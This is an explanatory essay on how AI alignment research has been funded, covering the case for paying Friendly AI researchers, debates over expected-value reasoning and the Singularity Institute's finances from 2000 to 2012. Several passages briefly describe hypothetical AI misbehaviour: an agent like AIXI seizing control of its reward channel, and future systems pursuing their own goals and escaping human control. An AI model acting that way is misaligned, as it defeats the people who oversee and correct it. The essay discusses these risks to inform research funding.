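# Paying people to solve AI alignment: the case for funding a dedicated Friendly AI researcher, and what happened when it was tried

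## Friendly AI, alignment and the ways research is paid for

Friendly AI research, now usually called alignment research, is the search for ways to build highly capable AI systems that benefit people without harming them. Since 2000, donors have paid named individuals and small teams to do this work full time. For most of that period the sums were small. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that donors gave around $9 million for AI safety work in 2017. In 2025, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until that year) alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Each payment depended on someone's guess that the recipient could make progress on an unsolved problem.

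### What Friendly AI meant

The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, in 2000. He set out the idea at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which defines it as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) describes such a system more plainly as "benevolent rather than malevolent; nice rather than hostile".

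This is hard because the definition covers every system past that threshold, including ones far past it. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to rewrite its own code would quickly surpass human intelligence, perhaps within weeks or hours. A safeguard that works only while the machine has limited intelligence, or only while it believes something false, would then fail when it was most needed. He took his standard of caution from engineering. A cautious toll company assumes that half the expected drivers will use its bridge, while a cautious engineer designs the same bridge for ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Friendly AI required the engineer's kind of caution, and therefore a first version with no unrecoverable errors.

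Yudkowsky split the technical work into "content", "acquisition" and "structure": getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, getting it to learn what is right, and getting it to want to learn. He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure in absolute terms, but that anyone able to build an AI clever enough to be dangerous would already have solved the general problem of learning. That left structure as the part specific to Friendly AI. Structure also had to tolerate mistakes, since he thought programmer error was nearly certain. Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes a later, more mathematical version of the same concern, a theory of decision-making for agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their own source code.

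The philosophical half of the problem is deciding what the AI should want. Yudkowsky argued that some target exists because, at a minimum, at least 95% of people would agree that an AI should not wipe out the species. He also thought that some moral disputes would turn out to be questions of fact. If two factions fight over which side of the road to drive on, and both want fewer accidents, a Friendly traffic controller picks whichever side has fewer accidents. He proposed basing the rest of the AI's values on the mental traits that nearly all humans share. He argued that if everyone's preferences were overlaid, the selfish ones would cancel, because each person's selfishness centres on a different person, while the altruistic ones would reinforce each other. He supported this step with an analogy to laser light, but had no data on whether human preferences behave this way, and he called a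 related part of the theory "still very tentative".

Yudkowsky soon revised his account of the objective. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, and act where those wishes agree. He joked that the text would stay current until late June, when he planned to have "an unexpected insight", and then added that it had taken two days. A donor to this research was therefore paying for both an engineering design and an answer to an open question in ethics, and the recipient could change the answer while still working on the design.

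### How "alignment" took over

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The new vocabulary followed at the end of 2014, when MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) counts that paper and work by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the earliest uses of the term, and dates the noun phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016. Academic and industry researchers adopted it over the next few years.

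Alignment now usually means the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. It includes most of what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI research. But a system that faithfully does what a malicious owner intends can be aligned without being Friendly.

The word "alignment" also spread to problems its first users did not have in mind. Jha and colleagues find three meanings in current research. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the task its user sets, so reducing a chatbot's false statements counts as alignment. Others judge a system by its effects on society, such as bias or polarisation, so a recommendation engine that does exactly what its designers wanted may still be misaligned. The oldest meaning, and the closest to Friendly AI, concerns future systems that might pursue their own goals and escape human control. An offer to fund "alignment"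 is therefore ambiguous, and money spent on one kind of alignment can work against another. Someone worried about misinformation will want models that make fewer factual errors, while someone worried about a takeover may object that the same work makes a possibly hostile system more competent.

### Why a solution is hard to buy

A city commissioning a bridge can specify what it needs and test the result. Funders of alignment research have no such specification, and Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that none is possible in general. People disagree about what an AI should aim at; even where they agree, their real wishes are hard to infer from their behaviour; and those wishes change over time, partly because people live among AI systems. Großmann also doubts that anyone could verify that a system is aligned. He cites a proof that, for sufficiently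 general kinds of software, no procedure can decide in every case whether a system has a given alignment property across all possible inputs. This is a worst-case result, and he grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Funders therefore have a better chance of knowing what they got if they pay for a bounded piece of the problem than if they pay for a full solution.

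Researchers have not converged on a shared approach either. Some people in the field expected alignment to eventually settle on common methods and a common idea of what counts as progress, as young sciences often do. By the end of 2024, the essay *The Field of AI Alignment* had called that hope "basically dead".

People who can judge the work are scarce too, as Yudkowsky recognised in 2001. He argued against having a board of "elderly but distinguished scientists" assess Friendly AI projects, because he thought a committee that could not solve the problem of AI was unlikely to solve the problem of Friendliness. He compared formal rules for Friendliness to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which could make a programmer who doesn't understand modularity write code that looks modular but probably isn't. He thought checklists and test problems would help but could not replace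 the judgement of people who understood the theory. Very few people did at the time, and one of them was Yudkowsky, who was himself seeking funding.

The shortage of grantmakers has outlasted the shortage of money. Muehlhauser (2026), who works at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years, and that most of this money depends on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet opportunities. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a recruitment notice, so Muehlhauser had a reason to stress scarcity, and some readers were unconvinced. One put the field at roughly 1,400 people and the grantmakers at about 50, or 28 workers for each, and asked why that was not enough. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied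 that the ratio leaves out much of the job, which is finding people who do not yet work on AI safety and persuading them to start. Both may be right, because renewing a grant to a known organisation takes little time, while deciding whether a stranger's unfamiliar idea has merit can take a great deal.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from the fact that nobody can safely put a very advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal workings, and then judge what the results imply for the advanced AI. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "fuzzy" task, one without clear criteria, on which reasonable experts may disagree, and they contrast it with checking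 a mathematical proof. Human judgement on such questions has a poor record. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiment and then Einstein's theory of relativity forced them to give it up. Researchers might discover an error about the alignment of a superintelligence only after someone had switched it on.

Some alignment research can still be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten specific kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can score. It compares AI research agents with 28 people who had each worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on the failure in question. Funders can measure progress on problems like these. The limitations listed in the paper include that the scores are only proxies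 for how a system behaves in use, and that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, a limit that matters here because Friendly AI, as Yudkowsky conceived it, was open-ended research.

### Six ways to pay

Funders have used several arrangements, and the differences matter most when things go badly. The sums in the examples that follow are invented.

When an institute employs researchers on a salary, donors give to the institute and its managers decide what the researchers do day to day. For example, a charity might raise $500,000 a year and pay four theorists out of it. A general support grant places the same trust in an organisation, but is larger and more formal. The funder might give $1 million over two years for the organisation to spend as it sees fit, whether on wages, rent or a line of research that nobody had thought of when the grant began.

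A grant to a person goes directly to the researcher instead of through an institute. A funder might pay a mathematician $80,000 to leave a job and think about alignment for a year, with a report due at the end. Someone who lives on such grants is called an independent researcher. A project grant ties the money to a specific piece of work, such as building and publishing a test of whether chatbots deceive their users for $200,000. A recipient who decides the test is a bad idea has to ask the funder before doing something else.

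A prize pays for work after it is done. A sponsor offers $50,000 for a solution to a stated problem, people work on it at their own expense, and judges pick a winner or decide not to award the prize. This favours problems with checkable answers and entrants with savings. An equity investment buys part of a company, so an investor who puts $5 million into a start-up that sells safety testing for AI models owns a share of whatever the company becomes worth.

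| Form of payment | Who bears the loss if the work fails | When the funder can stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| Salary at an institute | The donors; the researcher keeps the wages | A donor can stop at any time unless bound by a pledge; the institute can end the job on notice |
| Grant to a person | The funder; the researcher may also lose ground in an ordinary career | At the end of the term, or between instalments |
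| Grant for a project | The funder, up to the last instalment paid | When the recipient misses a milestone, if the agreement sets any |
| General support | The funder | Usually only by declining to renew |
| Prize | The entrants, who worked unpaid; the sponsor loses only the cost of running the contest | The sponsor owes nothing unless an entry meets the terms |
| Equity investment | The investors, up to the amount they put in | They can refuse the next round but cannot withdraw what the company has spent |

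A funder's right to stop paying offers less protection than it appears to when that funder supplies most of an organisation's budget, because ending the grant may end the organisation. With equity, the investor's return depends on the company's profits, so a firm can fail at alignment and still make its investors a lot of money, or it can find something valuable, give it away and go bankrupt. A prize protects the sponsor best, but a prize for solving alignment as a whole would need judges who could recognise the solution, and the field lacks such judges.

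None of these contracts covers the largest possible loss. If research visibly fails, somebody loses money. Bowkis and colleagues worry that research could instead fail unnoticed and produce a persuasive case that a dangerous system is safe. Acting on that case would harm people who never signed a contract.

### Three questions for every case

Attempts to pay for alignment research vary in size by a factor of many thousands. Manifund, a platform that channels donations to small projects, lists Coefficient Giving's grants as ranging from $12,000 to $160 million. The same three questions apply to every attempt.

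A funder can find recipients through open applications, personal acquaintance, reputations earned in another field or its own search, and these methods can lead to very different choices. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications. Muehlhauser describes staff who identify a gap, recruit a founder to fill it and help the new project start, in which case the funder later has to assess a project it helped design.

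The work might be judged by the funder's staff, outside academics, other people in the same small field, or nobody. The evidence they used also matters. A count of papers shows that researchers were busy, and an expert's opinion shows that one informed person was impressed, but neither shows that an advanced AI would be any safer.

If the work disappointed, the funder may have cut the grant, let it lapse, attached conditions or carried on. The funder may also have been unable to tell disappointing work from slow progress on a hard problem, in which case the decision to continue rested on much the same faith as the decision to begin.

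## The argument for paying someone to solve the problem

Supporters of the Singularity Institute made the case for funding Friendly AI research piecemeal, in talks, appeals and comment threads, mostly between 2009 and 2014. Put together, it has seven premises:

1. The stakes are extreme.
2. Nobody will solve the problem by default.
3. Companies and universities spend too little on it.
4. Work done early helps.
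5. Some identifiable person or team can make progress.
6. Money is what holds them back.
7. Funding them does no harm that outweighs the good.

A donor has to accept all seven. For example, someone who thinks the stakes are enormous but that the researchers lack ideas rather than money has no reason to donate.

### The stakes, and who else would deal with them

Luke Muehlhauser, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, was running the Singularity Institute when he wrote *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). To show what was at stake, he used a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Bostrom called humanity's potential "literally astronomical" and concluded that anyone with an impersonal concern for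 humankind should care above all about existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or its future is permanently ruined. Muehlhauser argued for putting AI first because a Friendly superintelligence could prevent the other catastrophes, while preventing an engineered plague would only buy time before the next dangerous technology.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did not accept the calculation. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), he told Yudkowsky that the number of future lives is a guess, and that it is very debatable whether to count lives allowed to exist alongside lives saved. Yudkowsky had already conceded that creating a life is worth less than saving one, though he thought the difference was less than a factor of ten.

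The premise does not depend on counting future people, however. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) counts only people alive today. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This is a good argument for large public spending if the risk is real and money can reduce it, but it does not show whether any particular donor's money would reduce it.

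Muehlhauser admitted that Friendly AI might be too hard for the best researchers humanity can produce, but thought that if nobody tries, "you almost certainly get uFAI", unfriendly AI. Carl Shulman, a research fellow at the institute, considered that kind of view much too pessimistic. In a forum discussion titled *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, he predicted that AI researchers would turn to safety in large numbers once advanced AI was visibly closer. He also thought AI systems could do much of the work. If 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in under 50 years, he reasoned, then a few hundred AIs of modest ability, running 1,200 times faster, should manage it in under a month. Wei Dai, another participant, replied that such systems might be better at making AI more capable than at the philosophical parts of the problem, and that people could check very little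 of fifty years' work in a month. Bowkis and colleagues later raised a similar worry about research that fails unnoticed.

Yudkowsky argued in the same discussion that the problem was neglected. He wrote that it is hard to add much to a rope that many people are already pulling, but that "this is not a well-tugged rope!" One reason to expect neglect is that everyone benefits from a safe superintelligence, so a company that pays for the research captures little of its value. Muehlhauser also thought universities were too conservative for work that looked weird to the mainstream.

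But people may also neglect a problem because they have judged that it is too early to act. Shulman noted that Bill Gates and the computer scientist Peter Norvig knew of the risk and thought action was premature. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, made a related point about biological weapons in the comments on GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued that private donors can do little about a danger until it is clear, and that once it is clear the military will probably spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. The premise that the problem was neglected holds up well for 2009. A single funder now gives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so today the premise has to be about some neglected kind of alignment research, or about the ratio of safety spending to other AI spending. In 2023 philanthropists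 spent about $100 million on AI safety, while roughly $25 billion went into building generative AI systems.

### Whether early money buys progress

The blogger Scott Alexander argued at Slate Star Codex that early work can succeed to the extent that the problem is philosophical. Although nobody could yet write the code to control a future AI, people could "figure out the broad category of problem we have to deal with". One of his examples was wireheading. People with electrodes in certain regions of the brain will press a stimulation button thousands of times an hour if given one. Yudkowsky, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thought a trained reader could tell from the equations alone that AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, has the same fault and would try to seize control of the channel that delivers its reward. Yudkowsky also called the research highly serial. Each step depends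 on the one before, so spending heavily later could not make up for the lost years.

Amodei's doubt applies here too. He thought most of the extreme technological threats then under discussion were poorly understood and far off, and that the difficulty with such threats was "whether it's possible to address the problem at all". Somebody has to do the work that produces the understanding, which partly answers his doubt. But early theorists must guess what kind of AI will be built, and a donor has no good way to tell which guess is right.

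Yudkowsky argued that if Friendly AI were an ordinary mathematics problem of no great importance, no one would doubt that paying for workshops and researchers would advance it. He thought people were wrongly inferring that the problem was intractable because it was important. A commenter replied that he expected progress but doubted success, since getting 80% of the way there would be worthless if someone else's unsafe AI arrived first. Shulman took a position between them, arguing that most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine will never invent one but are still worth funding.

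That reply supports funding the field more strongly than it supports funding any one recipient. Muehlhauser claimed that the Singularity Institute could buy many kinds of risk reduction "more efficiently than other groups can", but informed people disagreed about who deserved the money. In *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, Kruel asked Goertzel what he would do with $100,000 for charity. Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a former research director of the institute, chose OpenCog, his own AI project. Karnofsky doubted that the institute had the right team.

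The forum post *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* models how much an extra dollar would lower the risk from AI. Let A be the probability that someone creates an AI, R the fraction of researchers whom 100 good papers would persuade to take safety seriously, and C the cost of one such paper. If every paper persuades an equal share, and persuaded researchers build safe machines, then a dollar lowers the risk by A × R ÷ (100 × C). With invented values of 50% for A, 20% for R and $50,000 for C, the reduction is one chance in 50 million per dollar. The post describes the field as "very far from the realm of diminishing returns".

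The model assumes that more money produces more papers. When Karnofsky interviewed representatives of the institute in February 2011, they said it spent around $500,000 a year and had no immediate plans for more funding. In the comments on Louie's fundraising appeal, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), Muehlhauser later objected that these answers had represented the institute badly, and he pointed to a strategic plan published since. The plan shows that the institute could think of ways to spend money. It is harder to establish whether a lack of money was limiting its output, and the interview is some evidence that in early 2011 it was not.

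### Whether the funding does harm

The institute's representatives told Karnofsky that publishing knowledge useful for building general AI could "work directly against our mission", which was to see a Friendly AI built before an unfriendly one. But when he asked about outside recognition, they mentioned that a friend of their community had joined Google's AGI team and that another might follow.

A more serious criticism is that money and publicity for AI safety helped start AI companies or speed them up. A commenter on Kruel's post wrote that OpenCog had begun inside the Singularity Institute, "as far as I know". The history of the leading companies is better evidence. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit and used it to reach Peter Thiel, one of the institute's largest donors, whose fund became an early backer of their company, DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn,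 a co-founder of Skype and another donor to the institute, also invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding.

Defenders reply that others would have built these companies anyway, and that it is better for people who worry about the risk to be among the leaders. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, argues that some ways of reducing the risk are open only to a competitive frontier company. His wife co-founded Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in that conclusion. Nobody can know how the 2010s would have gone without the Singularity Summit, and Altman's remark is one man's opinion, but any early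 backer could easily claim that the same thing would have happened without them. The criticism applies much more to conferences, publicity and investment than to a theorist's salary. That distinction was of limited use to the institute's donors, since the same organisation ran the summit and employed the theorists.

### The calculation

Under these premises, a donation saves an expected (*p* − *q*) × *N* lives, where *p* is the chance that it prevents a catastrophe, *q* is the chance that it causes one, and *N* is the number of lives at stake.

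Suppose a donor pays a researcher $100,000 for a year, and the research has a one in 10 million chance of preventing the deaths of 8 billion people. The donation then saves 800 lives in expectation, at $125 each. If the donor could otherwise save a life for $5,000 by paying for health care in poor countries, funding the research saves 40 times as many lives per dollar in expectation. All of these inputs are invented, and the result depends on them.

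| What changes | Chance of preventing catastrophe | Chance of causing it | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 10 million | 0 | 8 billion | 800 |
| The chance is 1,000 times smaller | 1 in 10 billion | 0 | 8 billion | 0.8 |
| Future people count | 1 in 10 million | 0 | 10¹⁶ | 1 billion |
| A smaller chance of harm | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 million | 8 billion | 400 |
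| A larger chance of harm | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million | 8 billion | −800 |
| A larger chance of harm, and future people count | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million | 10¹⁶ | −1 billion |

Health care becomes a better use of money than the research once the chance of success falls below one in 400 million, and nobody can measure a probability that precisely. I think the last row matters more than any single number, because raising the stakes multiplies the harm as much as the benefit. A donor therefore cannot tell from the immense value of the future whether a gift helps or hurts.

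Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, publicly estimated the lives saved per dollar in the closing talk of the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, she put the risk from AI at 7% and the lives affected at about 7 billion, and ended by recommending that people fund AI research and the institute. Her estimate was about eight lives per dollar. She warned the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but said that the bargain seemed robust and that a slower arrival of advanced AI might make it about ten times smaller. The New Atlantis reporter found the dollar values "especially silly". Defenders later argued that she had been estimating the value of work on AI risk in general, not of gifts to the institute. Salamon lowered the estimate in later years and said she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

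If a dollar saves eight lives in expectation out of 7 billion, it has about one chance in 900 million of saving the world, and a yearly budget of $500,000 has about one chance in 1,750. That estimate is bold but not absurd. However, a 7% risk to 7 billion people amounts to 490 million expected deaths, so at eight lives per dollar, $61 million would remove the whole risk. Salamon was estimating the value of the next dollar, and returns would presumably fall well before spending reached $61 million. Even so, donors have since spent many times that sum without removing the risk.

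One forum user, inspired by the talk, tried the exercise with a chance of harm included. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* gives a 20% chance to a world where intelligence is a clean quantity and AI advances fast, 60% to one where it is messy and AI advances slowly, and 20% to anything else. The fast and slow worlds came out about equally important but called for different actions. On these estimates, a gift to the institute would do good in the fast world but harm in the slow one, where combining theory meant for clean designs with discouraging work on messy ones would increase the danger.

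### When the chance is tiny

Some supporters responded to doubts about the probability of success by saying that it didn't matter. GiveWell had met many people who believed that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best, because humanity's survival is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

A thought experiment that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging illustrates the problem with this reply. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people. You think the threat is almost certainly empty. But the stranger can name any number of victims, and however small the probability you assign to the threat, some number is large enough that the expected harm of refusing outweighs five dollars. Anyone who always acts on expected value has to pay, and has to pay the next stranger who makes the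 same threat.

A critic quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) applied the same complaint to MIRI. If 10⁵² future lives are at stake, a $1,000 gift that lowers the risk of doom by 10⁻¹⁷ saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation, while one that lowers it by 10⁻⁶⁵ saves a ten-trillionth of a life. The critic called both probabilities "literally just made up". They are, but the smaller one is no more modest than the larger, because anyone who picks it is claiming to know to 48 more decimal places that the gift is useless.

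The Singularity Institute did not use the tiny-chance argument. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky told its representatives that he considered the argument a Pascal's mugging and would not endorse the project on that basis. They agreed: "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." Without that argument, the case for funding is harder to make, because supporters have to show that the chance is substantial. Their case then depends entirely on the weaker premises about neglect, early work and the ability of a particular team.

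### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky's GiveWell essay criticizes a broader habit, which he called explicit expected value: roughly estimating the good a donation does and acting on the estimate as though it were a measurement. He compared it to preferring a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The site BeerAdvocate avoided this mistake by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average, which was then 3.66. Under that rule, a beer with three five-star reviews is rated 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 is rated 4.70.

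For donations he proposed the same correction in a more general form, with mathematics by Amodei. Start with a prior, which is what you would expect an action of this kind to achieve before seeing the estimate. Let the prior be a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m₀* and standard deviation *s₀*. The new estimate is *m₁*, and its error is also normal, with standard deviation *s₁*. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives a revised expectation of

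(*m₀*/*s₀*² + *m₁*/*s₁*²) ÷ (1/*s₀*² + 1/*s₁*²)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate in which the less certain of the two counts for less.

A donor starts with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where one unit is the ordinary spread in how much good the donor's actions do. Someone then claims that a donation is worth 10. The donor's revised expectation is 8 if the error on the claim is 0.5, 5 if the error is 1, and about 0.1 if the error is 10. If the claim is instead 1,000 with an error of 1,000, the revised expectation is 1,000 ÷ 1,000,001, or about 0.001, so the donor should expect less good from this donation even though the claim is a hundred times larger.

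When the error is as large as the estimate *X*, the revised value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), which shrinks as *X* grows. Karnofsky contrasted this with the rough discounts that people apply to look cautious. If a donor assumes a 99.99% chance that a claim of 1,000,000 is worthless, the remaining 0.01% still leaves an expected value of 100, enough to beat nearly anything else the donor could do. The formula gives a value of one millionth for the same claim.

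The result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the claim is 1,000 and the error only 10, the revised value is 9.9, which would make the donation outstanding. So the formula allows for large claims, and a charity can support one with evidence that narrows the error. Karnofsky gave most weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of argument support, because independent errors tend to cancel. He did not recommend putting numbers into the formula for real charities, and trusted informed intuition more.

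The adjustment also helps with a related problem, the optimizer's curse. A donor who compares many rough estimates and picks the highest will tend to pick one that is too high. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's essay as an existing solution, though he had not mentioned the curse by name.

### What the critics said

Critics objected to using a bell curve as the prior, but few disputed that a donor should combine a prior with an estimate. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, which encourages donations to effective charities, agreed with discounting weak evidence and said his group did so informally. But he thought a normal distribution, or a log-normal one (a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten), was wrong for cases like the mugging. He said that even in global health, some programmes do net harm and others pay for themselves,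 and neither fits a log-normal curve.

Shulman pressed this further in the comments under Louie's appeal. A bell curve gives almost no probability to values far from its centre, so a donor who starts with one has nearly ruled out enormous successes before looking at any evidence. Yet such successes have happened, including the eradication of smallpox. He argued that even the log-normal version would rule out humanity's long-term survival in advance. A world in which actions can have vast effects does not need laws of physics much more complicated than ours, so he saw no reason to treat it as vastly less likely. Without such a reason, the adjustment amounted to "assuming the problem away, not addressing it".

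Louie was blunter, calling the adjustment a finger on the scale that returns every result to what feels right to the evaluator. Karnofsky answered that requiring extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims is different from ignoring them, and that he had told the institute what evidence would change his mind. He told Shulman that he had not committed to a particular distribution, and that many people whose priors were closer to his own had not noticed what those priors implied about muggings.

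Both sides therefore had to defend a prior, and small changes in a prior can change the answer a lot. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's essay, took a published figure of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000. Researchers can collect data on the spread for deworming, but there is no comparable set of past attempts to make a superintelligence safe.

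Shulman thought the institute needed neither the tiny-chance argument nor a one-in-ten chance of saving the world, the figure others in the MIRI discussion were debating. He calculated that a one-in-ten chance would make its work worth trillions of dollars. Governments had spent more than $100 million on tracking asteroids, although the yearly risk of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is about one in 100 million, and few people call that spending a Pascal's mugging. The comparison supports spending money on small chances. It gives weaker support to the estimate itself, because astronomers can count asteroids and craters, while the chance that a given researcher will make AI safe is still a matter of judgement.

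## The Singularity Institute and its support of Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2000 to 2012

Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. Until 2007, the institute stated on its tax returns that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

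The project was Yudkowsky's own, so the founders did not have to look for a researcher. He was 20 and self-taught, with no degree. His reputation rested on the large amount of writing he had posted online, and a prospective donor in 2000 had little else to judge him by. At 17 he had written the first version of an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". He followed it in 1998 with "Coding a Transhuman AI", a design for a machine that could improve itself. By 1999 he was running a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the institute's term for the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

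### What he promised, and how his view of the danger changed

In 1999 Yudkowsky was more afraid of nanotechnology than of AI. He wrote on a mailing list that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving, and that a war fought with self-replicating machines could come before 2015, perhaps as early as 2003. He wanted a superintelligence to arrive first, and said he was "not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". He considered 2020 a realistic date for a seed AI, meaning one that can understand and rewrite itself, and 2006 the most optimistic date for his own project.

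The institute made a similar forecast on its website in October 2000. It guessed that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. The founders also wrote that they believed an AI of their design would be friendly, and that the institute would not exist if they thought otherwise. The next year, Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that donations were now tax-deductible. He wrote that the institute's long-term aim was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI.

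Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. This reversed the practical advice, which had been to build one quickly because a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. If the machine instead pursues whatever goals its builders happen to give it, rushing is dangerous, and the builders need a theory of goals before they write the program.

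The institute adopted the second plan. Its new executive director, Emerson (2004), told supporters in the bulletin *The SIAI Voice* that the design for the AI was "close to completion" but that much work remained on the theory of Friendliness. The institute would not start any project that might threaten humanity's existence until someone had proved the net result would be good. Almost seven years later, its representatives told Karnofsky they were still trying to lay the basic groundwork.

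Someone who donated in 2000 had therefore funded a software project with a rough delivery date, and by 2004 the organisation was working on a theory with no date. This is a poor forecasting record. But the change of mind may also have been the most valuable result of those years, because the original plan was to build a superintelligence as fast as possible and trust the design. A contract that paid only for a finished AI would have penalised Yudkowsky for noticing the problem with that plan.

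### Where the money came from

The institute raised little money at first. In May 2004 it was looking for major donors who would together match up to $10,000 of other people's gifts, for a possible total of $20,000. All of it would go to "a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky" while he worked on Friendliness theory. The first pledge was $2,000. Emerson also published a list of the donors from March and April, naming all but one, who was anonymous. Edwin Evans gave $7,000, Mikko Rauhala gave $1,200, two people gave $200 each, and five monthly donors gave a combined $280 a month. If the monthly donors paid in both months, the total was $9,160, about three quarters of it from Evans.

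Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, changed the scale of the institute's funding. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched other people's donations up to $100,000. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, and their combined $323,000 made up most of that year's donations. In early 2011 the institute's representatives roughly estimated that it had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that, between a third and a half. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors* lists $1,627,000 in lifetime donations from Thiel's foundation.

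Some of the small donors also kept giving. Evans, who later chaired the board, has given $639,196 in total, and Rauhala has given $67,851.

The reasons such people gave money are seldom on record, but Jaan Tallinn's are. The representatives told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none, and became a donor. That was more effort than most donors make, but it tested whether AI was dangerous, not whether the institute could remove the danger.

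ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of the institute's tax filings, lists these totals for 2010 to 2012.

| Year | Donations | Programme income | Total income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |

These figures are higher than the $500,000 a year that the representatives told Karnofsky the institute spent. The 2010 programme income came from the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, which roughly paid for itself. Without the conference, 2010 spending comes to about $486,000, so the representatives had probably left the conference out of their figure.

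### What Yudkowsky was paid

The institute initially paid Yudkowsky through research grants, beginning in 2002. The filings describe the work as having "unique relevance and value" to the Singularity, to AI or to Friendly AI. They also state that, because he was an officer of the institute, no public funds went into the grants. This seems to conflict with the 2004 appeal, which asked the public to pay him, unless "public funds" meant government money.

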